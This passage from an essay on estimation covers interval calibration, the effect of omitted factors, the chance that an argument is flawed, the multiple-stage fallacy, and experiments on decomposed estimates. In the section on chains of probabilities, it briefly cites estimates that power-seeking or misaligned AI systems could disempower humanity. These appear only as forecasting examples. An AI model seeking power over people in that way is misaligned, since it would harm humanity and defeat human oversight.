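Researching the listed factors reduces both the stated and the correct variance by 0.169. The stated variance falls by nearly four fifths, from 0.214 to 0.045, while the correct variance falls only from 0.442 to 0.273 because it still includes 0.228 from the unlisted factor. That factor's share of the correct variance rises from about half to 83%. If the estimator continued until every listed factor was known exactly, the interval would shrink to a single number that was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6.

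In the ten-question example at the start, the interval score improved even though coverage fell to 50%. Here the score gets worse too. On the logarithmic scale, the stated interval's expected score rises from about 1.9 before the research to 2.3 after it. If the estimator had included the unlisted factor, the score would have improved from about 1.7 to 1.3. So the research was worth doing, but the estimator should have narrowed the interval less.

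An omission does more harm when it is large relative to the uncertainty in the listed factors. If the unlisted factor had an interval of only ×/÷ 1.2, coverage would be 89% before the research and 88% after. An omission that usually shifts the result in one direction is worse than a balanced one. If the unlisted factor were centred on 1.5 instead of 1, still with an interval of ×/÷ 3, coverage would be about 70% before the research and 44% after.

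A direct estimate may avoid this problem. Someone who knows roughly how many tuners work in a few similar cities has a figure that already reflects the schools, churches and part-timers, even if they never think of them. In this example, the direct range of ×/÷ 4.5 is about as wide as the correct one only because of the numbers chosen. A person who guesses the whole quantity may still make the range too narrow or too wide.

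The same thing happens when people fit a wrong formula to data. *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) describes a machine whose output would be 0.65 times the effort put in if there were no friction. The real machine loses some output to friction, and the loss grows with effort. An analyst who doesn't know about the friction tries to find the 0.65 by fitting a straight line to noisy measurements. With 11 measurements, the estimate is 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91, it is 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The correct value is about three standard deviations from the first estimate and more than six from the second. With unlimited data, the analyst would be certain that the value was 0.565.

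O'Hagan then added a flexible term for the gap between formula and reality. The range became much wider and no longer got worse with more data, but it still missed the true value. He concludes that analysts need to know something about how the formula fails, for example, that friction is negligible at low effort and always reduces output. A margin chosen without such knowledge may still be too small or in the wrong place.

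### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply similar reasoning to the risk of catastrophes. When a report calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, they argue, it gives the probability only on the condition that the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the argument is sound. The probability a reader needs is

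P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The report gives only P(*X* | *A*), here 10<sup>−9</sup>. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second term is then 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup>, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

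To show that one in a thousand isn't pessimistic, Ord and colleagues cite a study of retractions in a database of biomedical papers. The raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, but the study estimated that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Papers can also contain serious errors without being retracted.

They divide the possible flaws into three kinds. A background theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may leave something out, or someone may make a mistake in the calculations. If calculation mistakes are independent of the rest, the chance that the argument is sound is

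P(*A*) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

The piano formula fails at the model stage, as did the prediction for Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old is an example of a failed theory. He calculated it from the planet's temperature and the conduction of heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The modern figure is about 4.5 billion years, more than a hundred times the top of his range. Both ranges were only about ×/÷ 1.4 wide.

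Long arguments have more places to go wrong. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory used about 30 steps to put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. Reducing the calculated figure further would then have essentially no effect on the overall risk estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at a later collider below 10<sup>−40</sup>. By Ord and colleagues' formula, the overall risk depends almost entirely on how likely the physicist's argument is to be wrong and how likely a disaster would be if it were.

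The weak point is P(*X* | not *A*), which the paper acknowledges is the hardest term to estimate. The thousandfold increase in its example depends on setting this term at one in a thousand. At one in a million, the total would be only about 2 in a billion, or twice the report's figure. The Brookhaven analysis may be a flawed argument with a true conclusion. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later found a gap in it. People could only observe a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit.

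Ord and colleagues acknowledge that doubt about an argument could in principle lower a probability as well as raise it, but if the calculated figure is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Nobody can remove the doubt completely, but an independent argument for the same conclusion reduces it, because both arguments would have to fail. They also apply the reasoning to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report should be taken at face value, the estimate would be 0.9 × 10<sup>−9</sup> + 0.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, or about one in ten million, which is a hundred times the report's figure.

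The formula also works for interval estimates if *X* is the event that the interval misses the truth. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an estimator's formula is inadequate. Their 90% interval misses 10% of the time if their formula is adequate and 70% of the time if it isn't. The overall chance of a miss is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 70% = 22%, so coverage is 78%.

Ord and colleagues expect the correction to be negligible for probabilities that aren't tiny, perhaps the difference between 10% and 10.001%. That holds if arguments rarely fail, as with carefully checked scientific papers, but a formula that someone wrote down in five minutes probably fails much more often. The risk of a bad formula also matters more at high nominal levels. If a bad formula makes the interval miss half the time, a 1% chance of one raises the miss rate of a 99.9% interval from 0.1% to 0.6% but hardly affects a 90% interval.

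### Chains of probabilities and the multiple-stage fallacy

People also estimate the chance of a single event by listing the stages that must come first, giving each a probability, and multiplying. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination this way. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, he named six stages: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". He gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, and Silver's published figure was 2%.

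By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's chain implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while betting on prediction markets implied a 74% chance that he would win the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, used the case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by breaking it into enough stages, and he identifies three faults that cause this.

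The most important mistake is failing to condition on the earlier stages. The probability for the fifth stage should be the chance that Trump passes it given that he has already passed four, and by then he is probably a stronger candidate than he seemed at the start. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a candidate's support is solid, which would give a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that it is fragile, which would give a 45% chance. Judged from the start, the chance of passing any given stage is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 45%, or about 50%. Multiplying that chance across six stages gives about 1.5%.

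The correct answer is 0.1 × 0.9<sup>6</sup> + 0.9 × 0.45<sup>6</sup>, or 6%, four times as high. Each success makes solid support more likely, so the conditional probabilities for the six stages rise: 50%, 53%, 59%, 66%, 74% and 80%. A candidate who has passed four stages has a 59% chance of passing the other two, rather than the 25% they would have if the stages were independent. Like correlated factors, the stages share a common cause. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know the rule tend to adjust too little, because imagining a run of victories changes their minds less than seeing one would.

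A decomposition can also leave out other routes to the outcome. The product of the stages equals the probability of the event only if every stage is necessary. Otherwise the forecaster has to add the probability of reaching the outcome some other way. Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case, but the later account on Arbital points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to make the sixth, a convention fight, unnecessary. Without the sixth stage, the chain gives 3%. The necessity of every stage is a structural assumption, and experiments with fault trees (diagrams of the ways a system can fail) also suggest that people easily miss what a list leaves out. In the piano example an omission could make the estimate too high or too low, but an omitted route always makes the estimated probability too low.

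The remaining fault is reluctance to use high probabilities. For the markets' 74% to be right, Trump needed something like a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and then an 80% chance at the convention. Yudkowsky observes that such figures would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had read that events people call 90% likely happen less than 90% of the time. But this caution is another form of the constant bias from the previous section, and it compounds across stages. If ten stages each have a true probability of 95%, the chain has a 60% chance of succeeding. A forecaster who says 85% for each stage, to be safe, gets 20%.

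The Trump case is weaker evidence than it may seem. An event with a 2% chance still happens one time in fifty, and Arbital concedes that a low probability may have been reasonable in 2015. It criticizes the 25% that the chain implied for the last two stages. Betting markets are an imperfect benchmark for that figure. Political Wire (2016) quotes Silver as saying that the prices at one betting exchange didn't make much sense together, and that Trump's odds there had fallen to 56% by the start of April. That is still more than twice the 25% implied by the chain.

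Silver wrote his own explanation after Trump had effectively won. According to Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Silver admitted that he hadn't built a real statistical model and suggested that a starting estimate of 10–12% would have been better. A six-stage chain gives 12% if each stage has a probability of 70%. Few people could say with confidence whether 70% or 50% is right for a stage called "Heightened scrutiny", yet using 70% instead of 50% at every stage changes the answer by a factor of seven.

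### When a chain of probabilities is valid

None of this makes the multiplication itself wrong. For any events *A*, *B* and *C*,

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*) × P(*C* | *A* and *B*)

That is a theorem, so the product is correct if the conditional probabilities are correct and all the stages are necessary. In a discussion under *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, one commenter gives the football World Cup as an example. A team has to survive each round to win, so the rules make every stage necessary, and forecasters can check their match probabilities against thousands of earlier matches. No rule made Silver's stages necessary, and he had no comparable record to check his probabilities against.

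Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, will work. Yudkowsky called his estimate an "egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional and that he had looked for other routes and found none nearly as likely. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he defends the method because it makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take or what could go wrong. Some readers of Yudkowsky's post objected to the word "fallacy" because a label makes it easy to dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it.

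But labelling probabilities "conditional" doesn't guarantee that they are. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, makes this point about a blogger's five-stage estimate that misaligned AI has a 2.6% chance of causing a catastrophe. The blogger explicitly conditioned each stage on the earlier ones. Harms objects that the blogger also took an "outside view" of the steps, judging each by how uncertain such things usually are, when a conditional probability requires imagining one specific situation in detail. To illustrate the problem, Harms splits humanity's survival over the next century into a hundred yearly stages. A vague 99% chance of survival for each year seems modest, but it implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century.

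Chains also help people find out where they disagree. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power. His short version has three premises: that people will be able to build such systems, that making them safe will be much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use, and that the unsafe ones will then disempower humanity. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares gives these premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the product to be 5%, at least one premise must be 37% or lower, so he and Carlsmith must differ by almost 50 points or more on at least one premise, which they can discuss. Soares also thought his 77% was probably too low, partly because he had answered quickly without allowing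 for the multiple-stage fallacy, and partly because a catastrophe could happen without all three premises being true.

Little evidence exists on whether such chains make forecasts better or worse. The pseudonymous writer niplav (2024) expected them to do worse and ran a small test with GPT-4, an early OpenAI language model, on 100 questions whose answers were already known. The model's average log score was −0.439 with direct estimates and −0.206 with chains of conditional probabilities, where closer to zero is better. But niplav told the model to give only a number for direct estimates and to write out the factors first for chains, so the improvement could come from the extra reasoning rather than the multiplication. niplav guesses that chains do push probabilities too close to zero, but that the benefit of thinking more carefully outweighs this.

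## Experiments comparing people's direct and decomposed estimates

To test whether decomposition helps, researchers usually ask one group to estimate a quantity directly and another to estimate the factors that make it up, then compare both results with the known answer. Most measured only the accuracy of the central estimates. The few who also asked people for ranges, or how sure they were, got less consistent results.

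### Early results on hard questions

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested 151 students at the Wharton School in Philadelphia on up to five questions. One was how many postcards the city's high-school pupils had sent for a radio contest. Half the students estimated the total directly. The others estimated the population of the metropolitan area, the percentage in high school, the percentage of those who took part, and the average number of cards per participant.

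The students formed three groups, which gave 13 comparisons. Decomposition had the lower median error ratio in 11, tied in one and was very slightly worse in one. Large errors were also rarer with decomposition. When students estimated how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in a year, 64% of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of decomposed ones.

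Decomposition helped most on the questions that students knew least about. Direct estimates of the number of American families had a median error ratio of only 1.3 or 1.4, so there was little room for improvement. For the postcards, the median error ratio was 831 in one group and 351 in another, and decomposition reduced these to 148 and 185. Still, more than half of the students who decomposed the question would have needed an interval wider than ×/÷ 100 to include the true value.

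MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval*, also found that decomposition improved accuracy, with questions such as the value of imported cars sold in the United States in a year. Six years later, one researcher from each team went back to the data to find out when it helped. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that it did so only for numbers that were both very large and unfamiliar. People have little feel for tens of millions, they argued, and tend to guess something more ordinary. Their reanalysis supported this:

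| Study and type of problem | Problems | Direct error ratio | Decomposed error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, smaller numbers, people roughly agreed | 5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1988, large numbers, people disagreed | 6 | 99.3 | 3.0 |
| 1975, smaller number | 1 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 1975, large numbers, high uncertainty | 3 | 18.0 | 5.7 |

The 99.3 isn't directly comparable with the 1975 figures, because it describes the error of a group's average answer, while they describe individuals. The table also omits five of the 1988 study's 16 problems because they fitted neither category. Sorting problems by how much people disagreed probably also sorts them partly by how badly people guessed.

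A misprint in the 1975 article supports the point about large numbers. The article originally gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of the correct 66.5 million. That would have been thousands of cards for every resident of Philadelphia, yet other papers repeated the number and nobody questioned it.

### Ten problems with mixed results

MacGregor and Armstrong then ran their own experiment. They recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper, assigned them at random to direct or decomposed questions, and collected 1,078 estimates on ten problems. The error ratios below are geometric means, which average the errors on a logarithmic scale.

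| Problem | True value | Direct error ratio | Decomposed error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents so far | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.54 million | 33.9 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 11.0 |
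| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat produced in the world per year | 4.24 billion | 45.7 | 6.92 |

Decomposition was significantly better on four problems (the coin, the area, the accidents and the wheat) and significantly worse on one (the Argentine immigrants). The other five differences could easily be due to chance.

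Decomposition improved the estimates of car accidents the most. The middle half of the direct estimates ran from 100,000 to about 1.5 million, so nearly everyone was far too low. The middle half of the decomposed estimates ran from 1.2 million to 63 million, which includes the true value. The published error ratio of 1.86 for the decomposed estimates can't be quite right. If a quarter of them lay below 1.2 million and a quarter above 63 million, the geometric mean of their error ratios must have been at least 2.7. Either figure would still be a very large improvement on the direct estimates' ratio of 93.

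The number of Argentine immigrants went wrong in the opposite direction. The decomposed version included the population of the United States, which people misjudged by a factor of about two. The remaining factors then had to reduce roughly 260 million people to 2,800, which introduced an extreme number, a factor of about 90,000, that the original problem didn't have. Many people have a fair sense of whether a few thousand or a few million Argentines arrive each year, but hardly anyone can judge a share of one in 90,000. The middle half of the decomposed estimates ran from 4,000 to 550,000, entirely above the true value.

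MacGregor and Armstrong describe decomposition as improving accuracy roughly 20-fold for the six large numbers. They subtracted the decomposed error ratio from the direct one for each problem and took the median difference, 19.78. Dividing one ratio by the other makes more sense for multiplicative errors, and it gives a median improvement of 3.4-fold. For the four small numbers, where decomposition did harm, subtraction gives a median increase of 4.58 in the error ratio, which they report as 458%, but division gives a median worsening of only about 1.4-fold. The pattern they predicted remains, but it is weaker and depends on a few problems with very large effects.

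### When decomposition improves accuracy

According to MacGregor and Armstrong, decomposition succeeds only if the target is hard to estimate, people can estimate the parts with smaller relative errors than the whole, and the errors in the parts are not strongly positively correlated.

They could check the second condition on six problems by comparing how much people's answers varied for the parts and for the whole. Answers varied less for the parts in the wheat, coin and presidents problems. Decomposition improved the estimates for wheat and the coin, and made little difference for the presidents. For *TV Guide*, the bank failures and the Argentine immigrants, answers varied at least as much for the parts, and decomposition had a higher error ratio than direct estimation each time. Six problems are too few to prove much, but the results fit the rule for products.

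Their practical advice is more doubtful. They suggest that an analyst first ask whether people feel uncertain about the target, then test the question on about 20 people. If the highest quarter of their answers averages seven digits or more, decomposition is worth considering. The analyst should then compare how widely people's direct and decomposed answers vary, and use the direct method if its answers vary less. In their own experiment, this last step would have ruled out decomposition for car accidents, their greatest success, because the direct estimates varied less, even though they were far too low.

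The limit of seven digits is also somewhat arbitrary. MacGregor and Armstrong first defined an extreme number as one with more than seven digits, then changed this to seven or more after reanalysing the older studies. The area of the United States, with its 20-fold gain, counts as extreme only under the new definition. Changing the units can also change whether a problem counts as extreme. The area has seven digits in square miles but ten in acres (about 2.3 billion), which would have made it extreme under the first definition too. Whether people have a feel for the quantity is probably what matters, and the number of digits is a rough sign of that.

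### Confidence after decomposition

MacGregor and Armstrong also asked people for the probability that their estimate was within 10% of the true value. This reverses the usual interval question, because the experimenter fixes the width and the estimator supplies the probability. Overconfidence still shows up as a hit rate below the stated probability.

| | Average stated probability | Share of answers within 10% | Gap |
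|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.9% | 10.9% | 28.0 points |
| Decomposed | 32.6% | 9.0% | 23.6 points |

Both groups were badly overconfident. The decomposers were less sure of their answers, and the authors conclude that decomposition made confidence slightly more appropriate. But the decomposers also gave fewer close answers, and in both groups the number of close answers was about 28% of the number expected.

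The question about the number of US presidents accounts for more than half of the average fall in confidence across the six problems with separate figures. The average stated probability on that question dropped from 64.4% to 35.2%, presumably because people asked directly can recall a number they learned at school. Confidence hardly changed on the wheat and coin problems, where decomposition made people more accurate.

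These data are evidence against the idea that splitting a problem automatically makes people feel too sure of the result. Before estimating, the decomposers also rated their own knowledge lower than the direct estimators did. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that working through the steps makes a problem seem harder. But the question about a 10% margin provides little evidence about 90% intervals. On most of these problems the typical error was a factor of five or more, so nearly all answers fell outside the margin. An estimate that improved from 93 times too low to twice too low still counted as a miss.

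### Agreement between people

Another possible measure of uncertainty is how much different people's answers vary. MacGregor and Armstrong compared the ratio between the 75th and 25th percentiles of the answers. It fell with decomposition on five problems and rose on the other five. Greater agreement did not reliably go with greater accuracy:

| Problem | True value | Middle half of direct estimates | Middle half of decomposed estimates |
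|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the US | 3.54 million | 10,000 to 2 million | 2.5 million to 5.8 million |
| Car accidents | 24.1 million | 100,000 to 1.5 million | 1.2 million to 63 million |
| Athletic shoes | 23.4 million | 1 million to 100 million | 56 million to 690 million |
| Argentine immigrants | 2,800 | 2,000 to 20,000 | 4,000 to 550,000 |

For the area, people who used decomposition agreed more closely and were right. For the accidents, they agreed less, but their range included the true value, unlike the range of direct estimates. For the athletic shoes, the direct answers were spread over a factor of 100 and the decomposed ones over a factor of about 12, but the narrower range lay entirely above the true value, so the closer agreement was not a sign of reliability. Everyone in the decomposition group had used the same formula, so any fault in it, or any factor that most people overestimate,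 would have shifted all their answers in the same direction.

This variation between people also differs from the uncertainty each person reports. Twenty people can give nearly identical estimates with very wide intervals, or very different estimates with narrow ones. MacGregor and Armstrong measured agreement and stated confidence but didn't ask for intervals.

### Two experiments with full distributions

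Two studies published in 1993 asked people for probability distributions, which give an interval at any nominal level, and the results disagreed. Hora, Dodd and Hora, in *The use of decomposition in probability assessments of continuous variables*, tested three quantities and found that decomposed distributions were much better calibrated than direct ones. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, in *Divide and conquer?*, found that decomposition had no significant effect on accuracy or calibration, though it replaced a tendency to underestimate with a tendency to overestimate.

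The choice of questions may explain part of the conflict. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that all three of Hora and colleagues' quantities had at least eight digits. One was the 1986 sales of a chain of drugstores in Hawaii. Elsewhere, decomposition did best on large, unfamiliar numbers like these.

Better knowledge of the factors doesn't seem to be the explanation. Henrion and colleagues gave people the US population, which many of MacGregor and Armstrong's participants got wrong. Henrion's participants also rated the parts as easier to estimate than the whole. Both should have favoured decomposition, but it brought no significant improvement.

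The switch from underestimating to overestimating suggests a more specific explanation. Suppose that decomposition tends to raise estimates of large quantities tenfold. If the direct estimates were typically 12 times too low, the decomposed ones are nearly right, and intervals of the same width contain the true value much more often. If the direct estimates were about three times too low, the decomposed ones are about three times too high, and neither accuracy nor coverage changes. If the direct estimates were already right, the decomposed ones are ten times too high. The same upward shift could therefore produce a large improvement, no effect or serious harm, depending on the questions.

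The 1994 data are consistent with this. For all six large quantities, the median direct estimate was too low, and for four of them the median decomposed estimate was too high, though only slightly for the area of the United States. For men's trousers, the median went from about a twelfth of the true number with direct estimates to about five times the true number with decomposed ones. The same effect would explain the conflicting results of the 1993 studies without assuming that either team made a mistake, though the 1994 data don't prove that it caused the conflict.

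Chance may also have played a part, because three quantities are very few for a test of calibration. Everyone's intervals for a given quantity are checked against the same true value, so if a widespread misconception about Hawaiian drugstores made them all miss, overall coverage would fall by as much as a third. Testing more quantities would reduce this problem, but recruiting more people wouldn't.

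### Averaging before or after recombining

*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* recommends collecting several estimates where possible, and describes how estimators can also apply more than one decomposition to the same problem before settling on a single answer. Unlike direct estimates, decomposed estimates from several people can be pooled at either of two stages. One can average people's estimates of each factor and then multiply the averages, or let each person complete the calculation and then average the results.

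For central estimates, the order makes no difference if the averages are geometric means, because averaging and adding logarithms gives the same result in either order. For whole distributions, it can matter a lot. Suppose two people agree that the city in the piano-tuner example has 1.2 million households and that a tuner does 800 tunings a year. One thinks 10% of households have a piano and tune it once a year, which gives 150 tuners. The other thinks 2.5% have one and tune it every four years, which gives about 9.

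If both people complete the calculation before their answers are pooled, the pooled distribution gives a 50% chance to 9 tuners and a 50% chance to 150. Pooling each factor first and then treating the factors as independent adds two combinations that neither person believes, such as 10% of households tuning every four years. Both give 37.5 tuners. This distribution gives a 25% chance to 9, a 50% chance to 37.5 and a 25% chance to 150, and its standard deviation on a logarithmic scale is about 30% smaller than when the final answers are pooled.

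The narrower distribution is wrong if each person is consistently optimistic or pessimistic about pianos, because pooling the factors first discards that correlation. If one person had been high on ownership and low on tuning, and the other the reverse, both would have arrived at 37.5, and pooling the factors first would have made the distribution wider than either person's calculation justified. Letting people finish their own calculations keeps any correlation within each person's views. Pooling by factor makes more sense if different people are experts on different factors.

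A person can also average several of their own estimates. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, build on a method in which a person makes an estimate, rejects it, makes another and combines the two. They used Fermi-style splitting to produce the estimates in their experiment and report that this can improve the combined answer. The gain depends on the two estimates having different errors. MacGregor and Armstrong describe earlier work in which people who had estimated a quantity by two methods usually settled on a value between the two results.

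### Software projects

Programmers often estimate how long a project will take by adding up estimates for its tasks. Because the estimates are added instead of multiplied, independent errors should partly cancel, but the resulting intervals have still been much too narrow.

Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed versus holistic estimates of effort required for software writing tasks*, asked advanced programming students to estimate their own working times for whole projects and for the separate tasks within them. Almost half of the actual times fell in the top or bottom 1% of the students' distributions, where only 2% should have been. Splitting the project into tasks didn't change this. Encouraging students to set generous upper and lower limits reduced the problem.

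Jørgensen and Moløkken's *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates* reports that the 98% intervals given by Connolly and Dean's students contained the actual value about 60% of the time, rising to about 70% when the students paid explicit attention to the limits. The paper also cites evidence that people are just as overconfident about small pieces of work. In one study, students' 90% intervals for 195 separate project activities contained the actual value 62% of the time. Professionals who said they were "almost certain" about 49 activities were right only 35% of the time. Overconfidence about the parts carries over to their sum or product, which may be why splitting the work made no difference for Connolly and Dean's students.

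Professional teams gave a similar result. In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen paid seven teams from a large consultancy to estimate two real projects, which had taken 1,340 and 766 hours of work. Each team estimated one project by listing its activities and the other by comparing it as a whole with past projects. For each project, the team gave a minimum, most likely and maximum number of hours, and the probability that the actual number would fall between the minimum and maximum.

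| | Direct estimates | Decomposed estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the most likely value | 51% | 26% |
| Average stated probability | 86% | 86% |
| Intervals containing the actual effort | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Median width, relative to the most likely value | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Decomposition halved the average error but left coverage unchanged at 43%. As in the ten-question example at the start, decomposition would have looked like a clear success if only the central estimates had been measured. But each method had only seven intervals, so a single hit or miss changes coverage by 14 points. And one of the three direct intervals that contained the actual value ran from 500 to 3,600 hours, which would have been too wide to be much use to a manager.

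Jørgensen gives reasons to doubt that decomposition's gain in accuracy would carry over to other projects. Lists of activities tend to leave something out, which lowers the total. Because most of the estimates were too high, such omissions could have made the decomposed ones more accurate by accident. In an earlier study by Moløkken, where estimates were usually too optimistic, professionals who listed activities were less accurate than those who judged the project as a whole. The direct method also depends on recalling similar projects. Only two teams could recall one and how long it had taken, and both came within 12% of the actual figure.

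Teams with a member who claimed to know "very much" about how to build the software gave intervals less than half as wide as those of the other teams. Only one of their four intervals contained the actual effort, compared with five of the other teams' ten. The sample is small, but it suggests that feeling sure about the parts of a project can be a reason to distrust the range for the whole.

### Probabilities of events

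Decomposition has a better record in calibrating probabilities when the calculation is a weighted average. The business students in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, described earlier, did better when they worked through a related event. The researchers attribute this partly to less random error and partly to less extreme answers. A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest components. Someone who would say 95% if the related event happened and 60% if it didn't can't end up above 95%, and will usually end up well below it. Since people who give extreme probabilities are often overconfident, averaging improves their calibration. Multiplying a chain of probabilities instead pushes the result towards zero.

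Decomposing a judgement can also reveal that a person's beliefs are inconsistent. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), participants forecast whether someone would take a certain action. They also estimated how likely that person would think the action was to succeed, and what chance of success the person would need before attempting it. If the expected chance is above the required one, the person should act, so a direct forecast below 50% contradicts the other two answers. Nearly 64% of participants contradicted themselves at least once in three questions. These contradictions show that the direct and decomposed methods draw on different beliefs, which someone using only one method would not notice, but they don't show which answer was wrong.

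### Whether extra effort explains the gains

Answering four questions takes longer than answering one, so decomposers may do better simply because they think harder. In several of these experiments they had more time. Jørgensen's teams got about 90 minutes to list activities and about 60 for the direct method, which was also less familiar to them. MacGregor and Armstrong gave decomposers half as many problems as direct estimators in the same session.

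Armstrong and colleagues came closest to controlling for time. They told one of their three groups to use a full 15 minutes, which gave direct estimators three minutes for each of their five answers and decomposers half a minute for each of their 30. Decomposition still had the lower median error on four of the five questions, but its advantage was modest. On the tobacco question, it reduced the error ratio from 9.0 to 5.7, compared with a reduction from 18.0 to 7.4 in another group that had no such instruction. Direct estimators may therefore have made good use of the extra time, although the researchers also changed the wording and order of the questions for the timed group. Cash prizes in a different group had no clear effect on accuracy.

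A newer paper, *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, compared two kinds of group discussion. In its experiment, 240 people in 60 groups of four first made individual estimates, with money at stake for accuracy. The experimenters then told half the groups to break the problem into steps and recalculate the answer, and the other half to share their numbers and combine them however they liked. The groups that broke the problem down were more accurate. Because every group deliberated, discussion alone can't explain the difference, but working through the steps may have demanded more thought than comparing numbers.

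Effort also can't explain why decomposition sometimes makes estimates worse. People who estimated Argentine immigration by breaking it into parts presumably worked harder than those who guessed directly, but their typical error was almost ten times as large. Extra thought seems to help when people draw on facts they know, and to hurt when they have to rely on quantities they can't judge.

### Who writes the formula

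In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote the formulas. Armstrong and colleagues chose parts that people had relatively good information about and that simple arithmetic could combine into the answer. Their participants couldn't forget a factor or count one twice, so the experiments mainly tested how well people estimate factors. Someone estimating alone also has to work out the right formula, and the earlier calculations show how much an omission can reduce coverage.

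The limited evidence suggests that people can write their own formulas, but that this is harder than using one supplied to them. Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 students who split two problems themselves with 11 who used a ready-made decomposition. Those who split the problems themselves gave worse estimates on both, though the differences weren't significant. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, trained people to write formulas to check an answer supplied by the researchers. Participants learned to write complete and useful formulas, but putting wrong facts into them could seriously bias the result. Experiments that supply the formula therefore test decomposition under favourable conditions, and a good result in one doesn't show that people can trust the narrow range they get from their own formula.

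## Experiments on how reasoning and question wording change people's intervals

The experiments on decomposition rarely asked for intervals. But psychologists have collected intervals on simpler questions for decades, and have tested whether the intervals improve when people first think about different things or when the question is worded differently. Few of these experiments involved multiplying factors, so applying their results to a Fermi estimate takes some inference.

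### How often intervals contain the truth

Alpert and Raiffa ran one of the first large tests of how well untrained people assess unknown quantities, described in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*. In a passage quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), they report that about twice as many true values fell outside people's 50% ranges as inside them, so the ranges contained only about a third of the true values. Moore and Healy (2008), in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, cite several studies in which 90% intervals contained the correct answer less than half the time.

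Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that people's intervals contain the true value too rarely mainly because they are too narrow on average, sometimes only 40% as wide as good calibration requires. With bell-shaped errors, a 90% interval that narrow would have a coverage of 49%. Some of the shortfall comes from inconsistent widths, because an interval that is too narrow loses more coverage than one that is too wide by the same amount gains. For example, if half of an estimator's 90% intervals are half as wide as they should be and the rest are one and a half times as wide, the average width is right, but coverage with bell-shaped errors is only about 79%.

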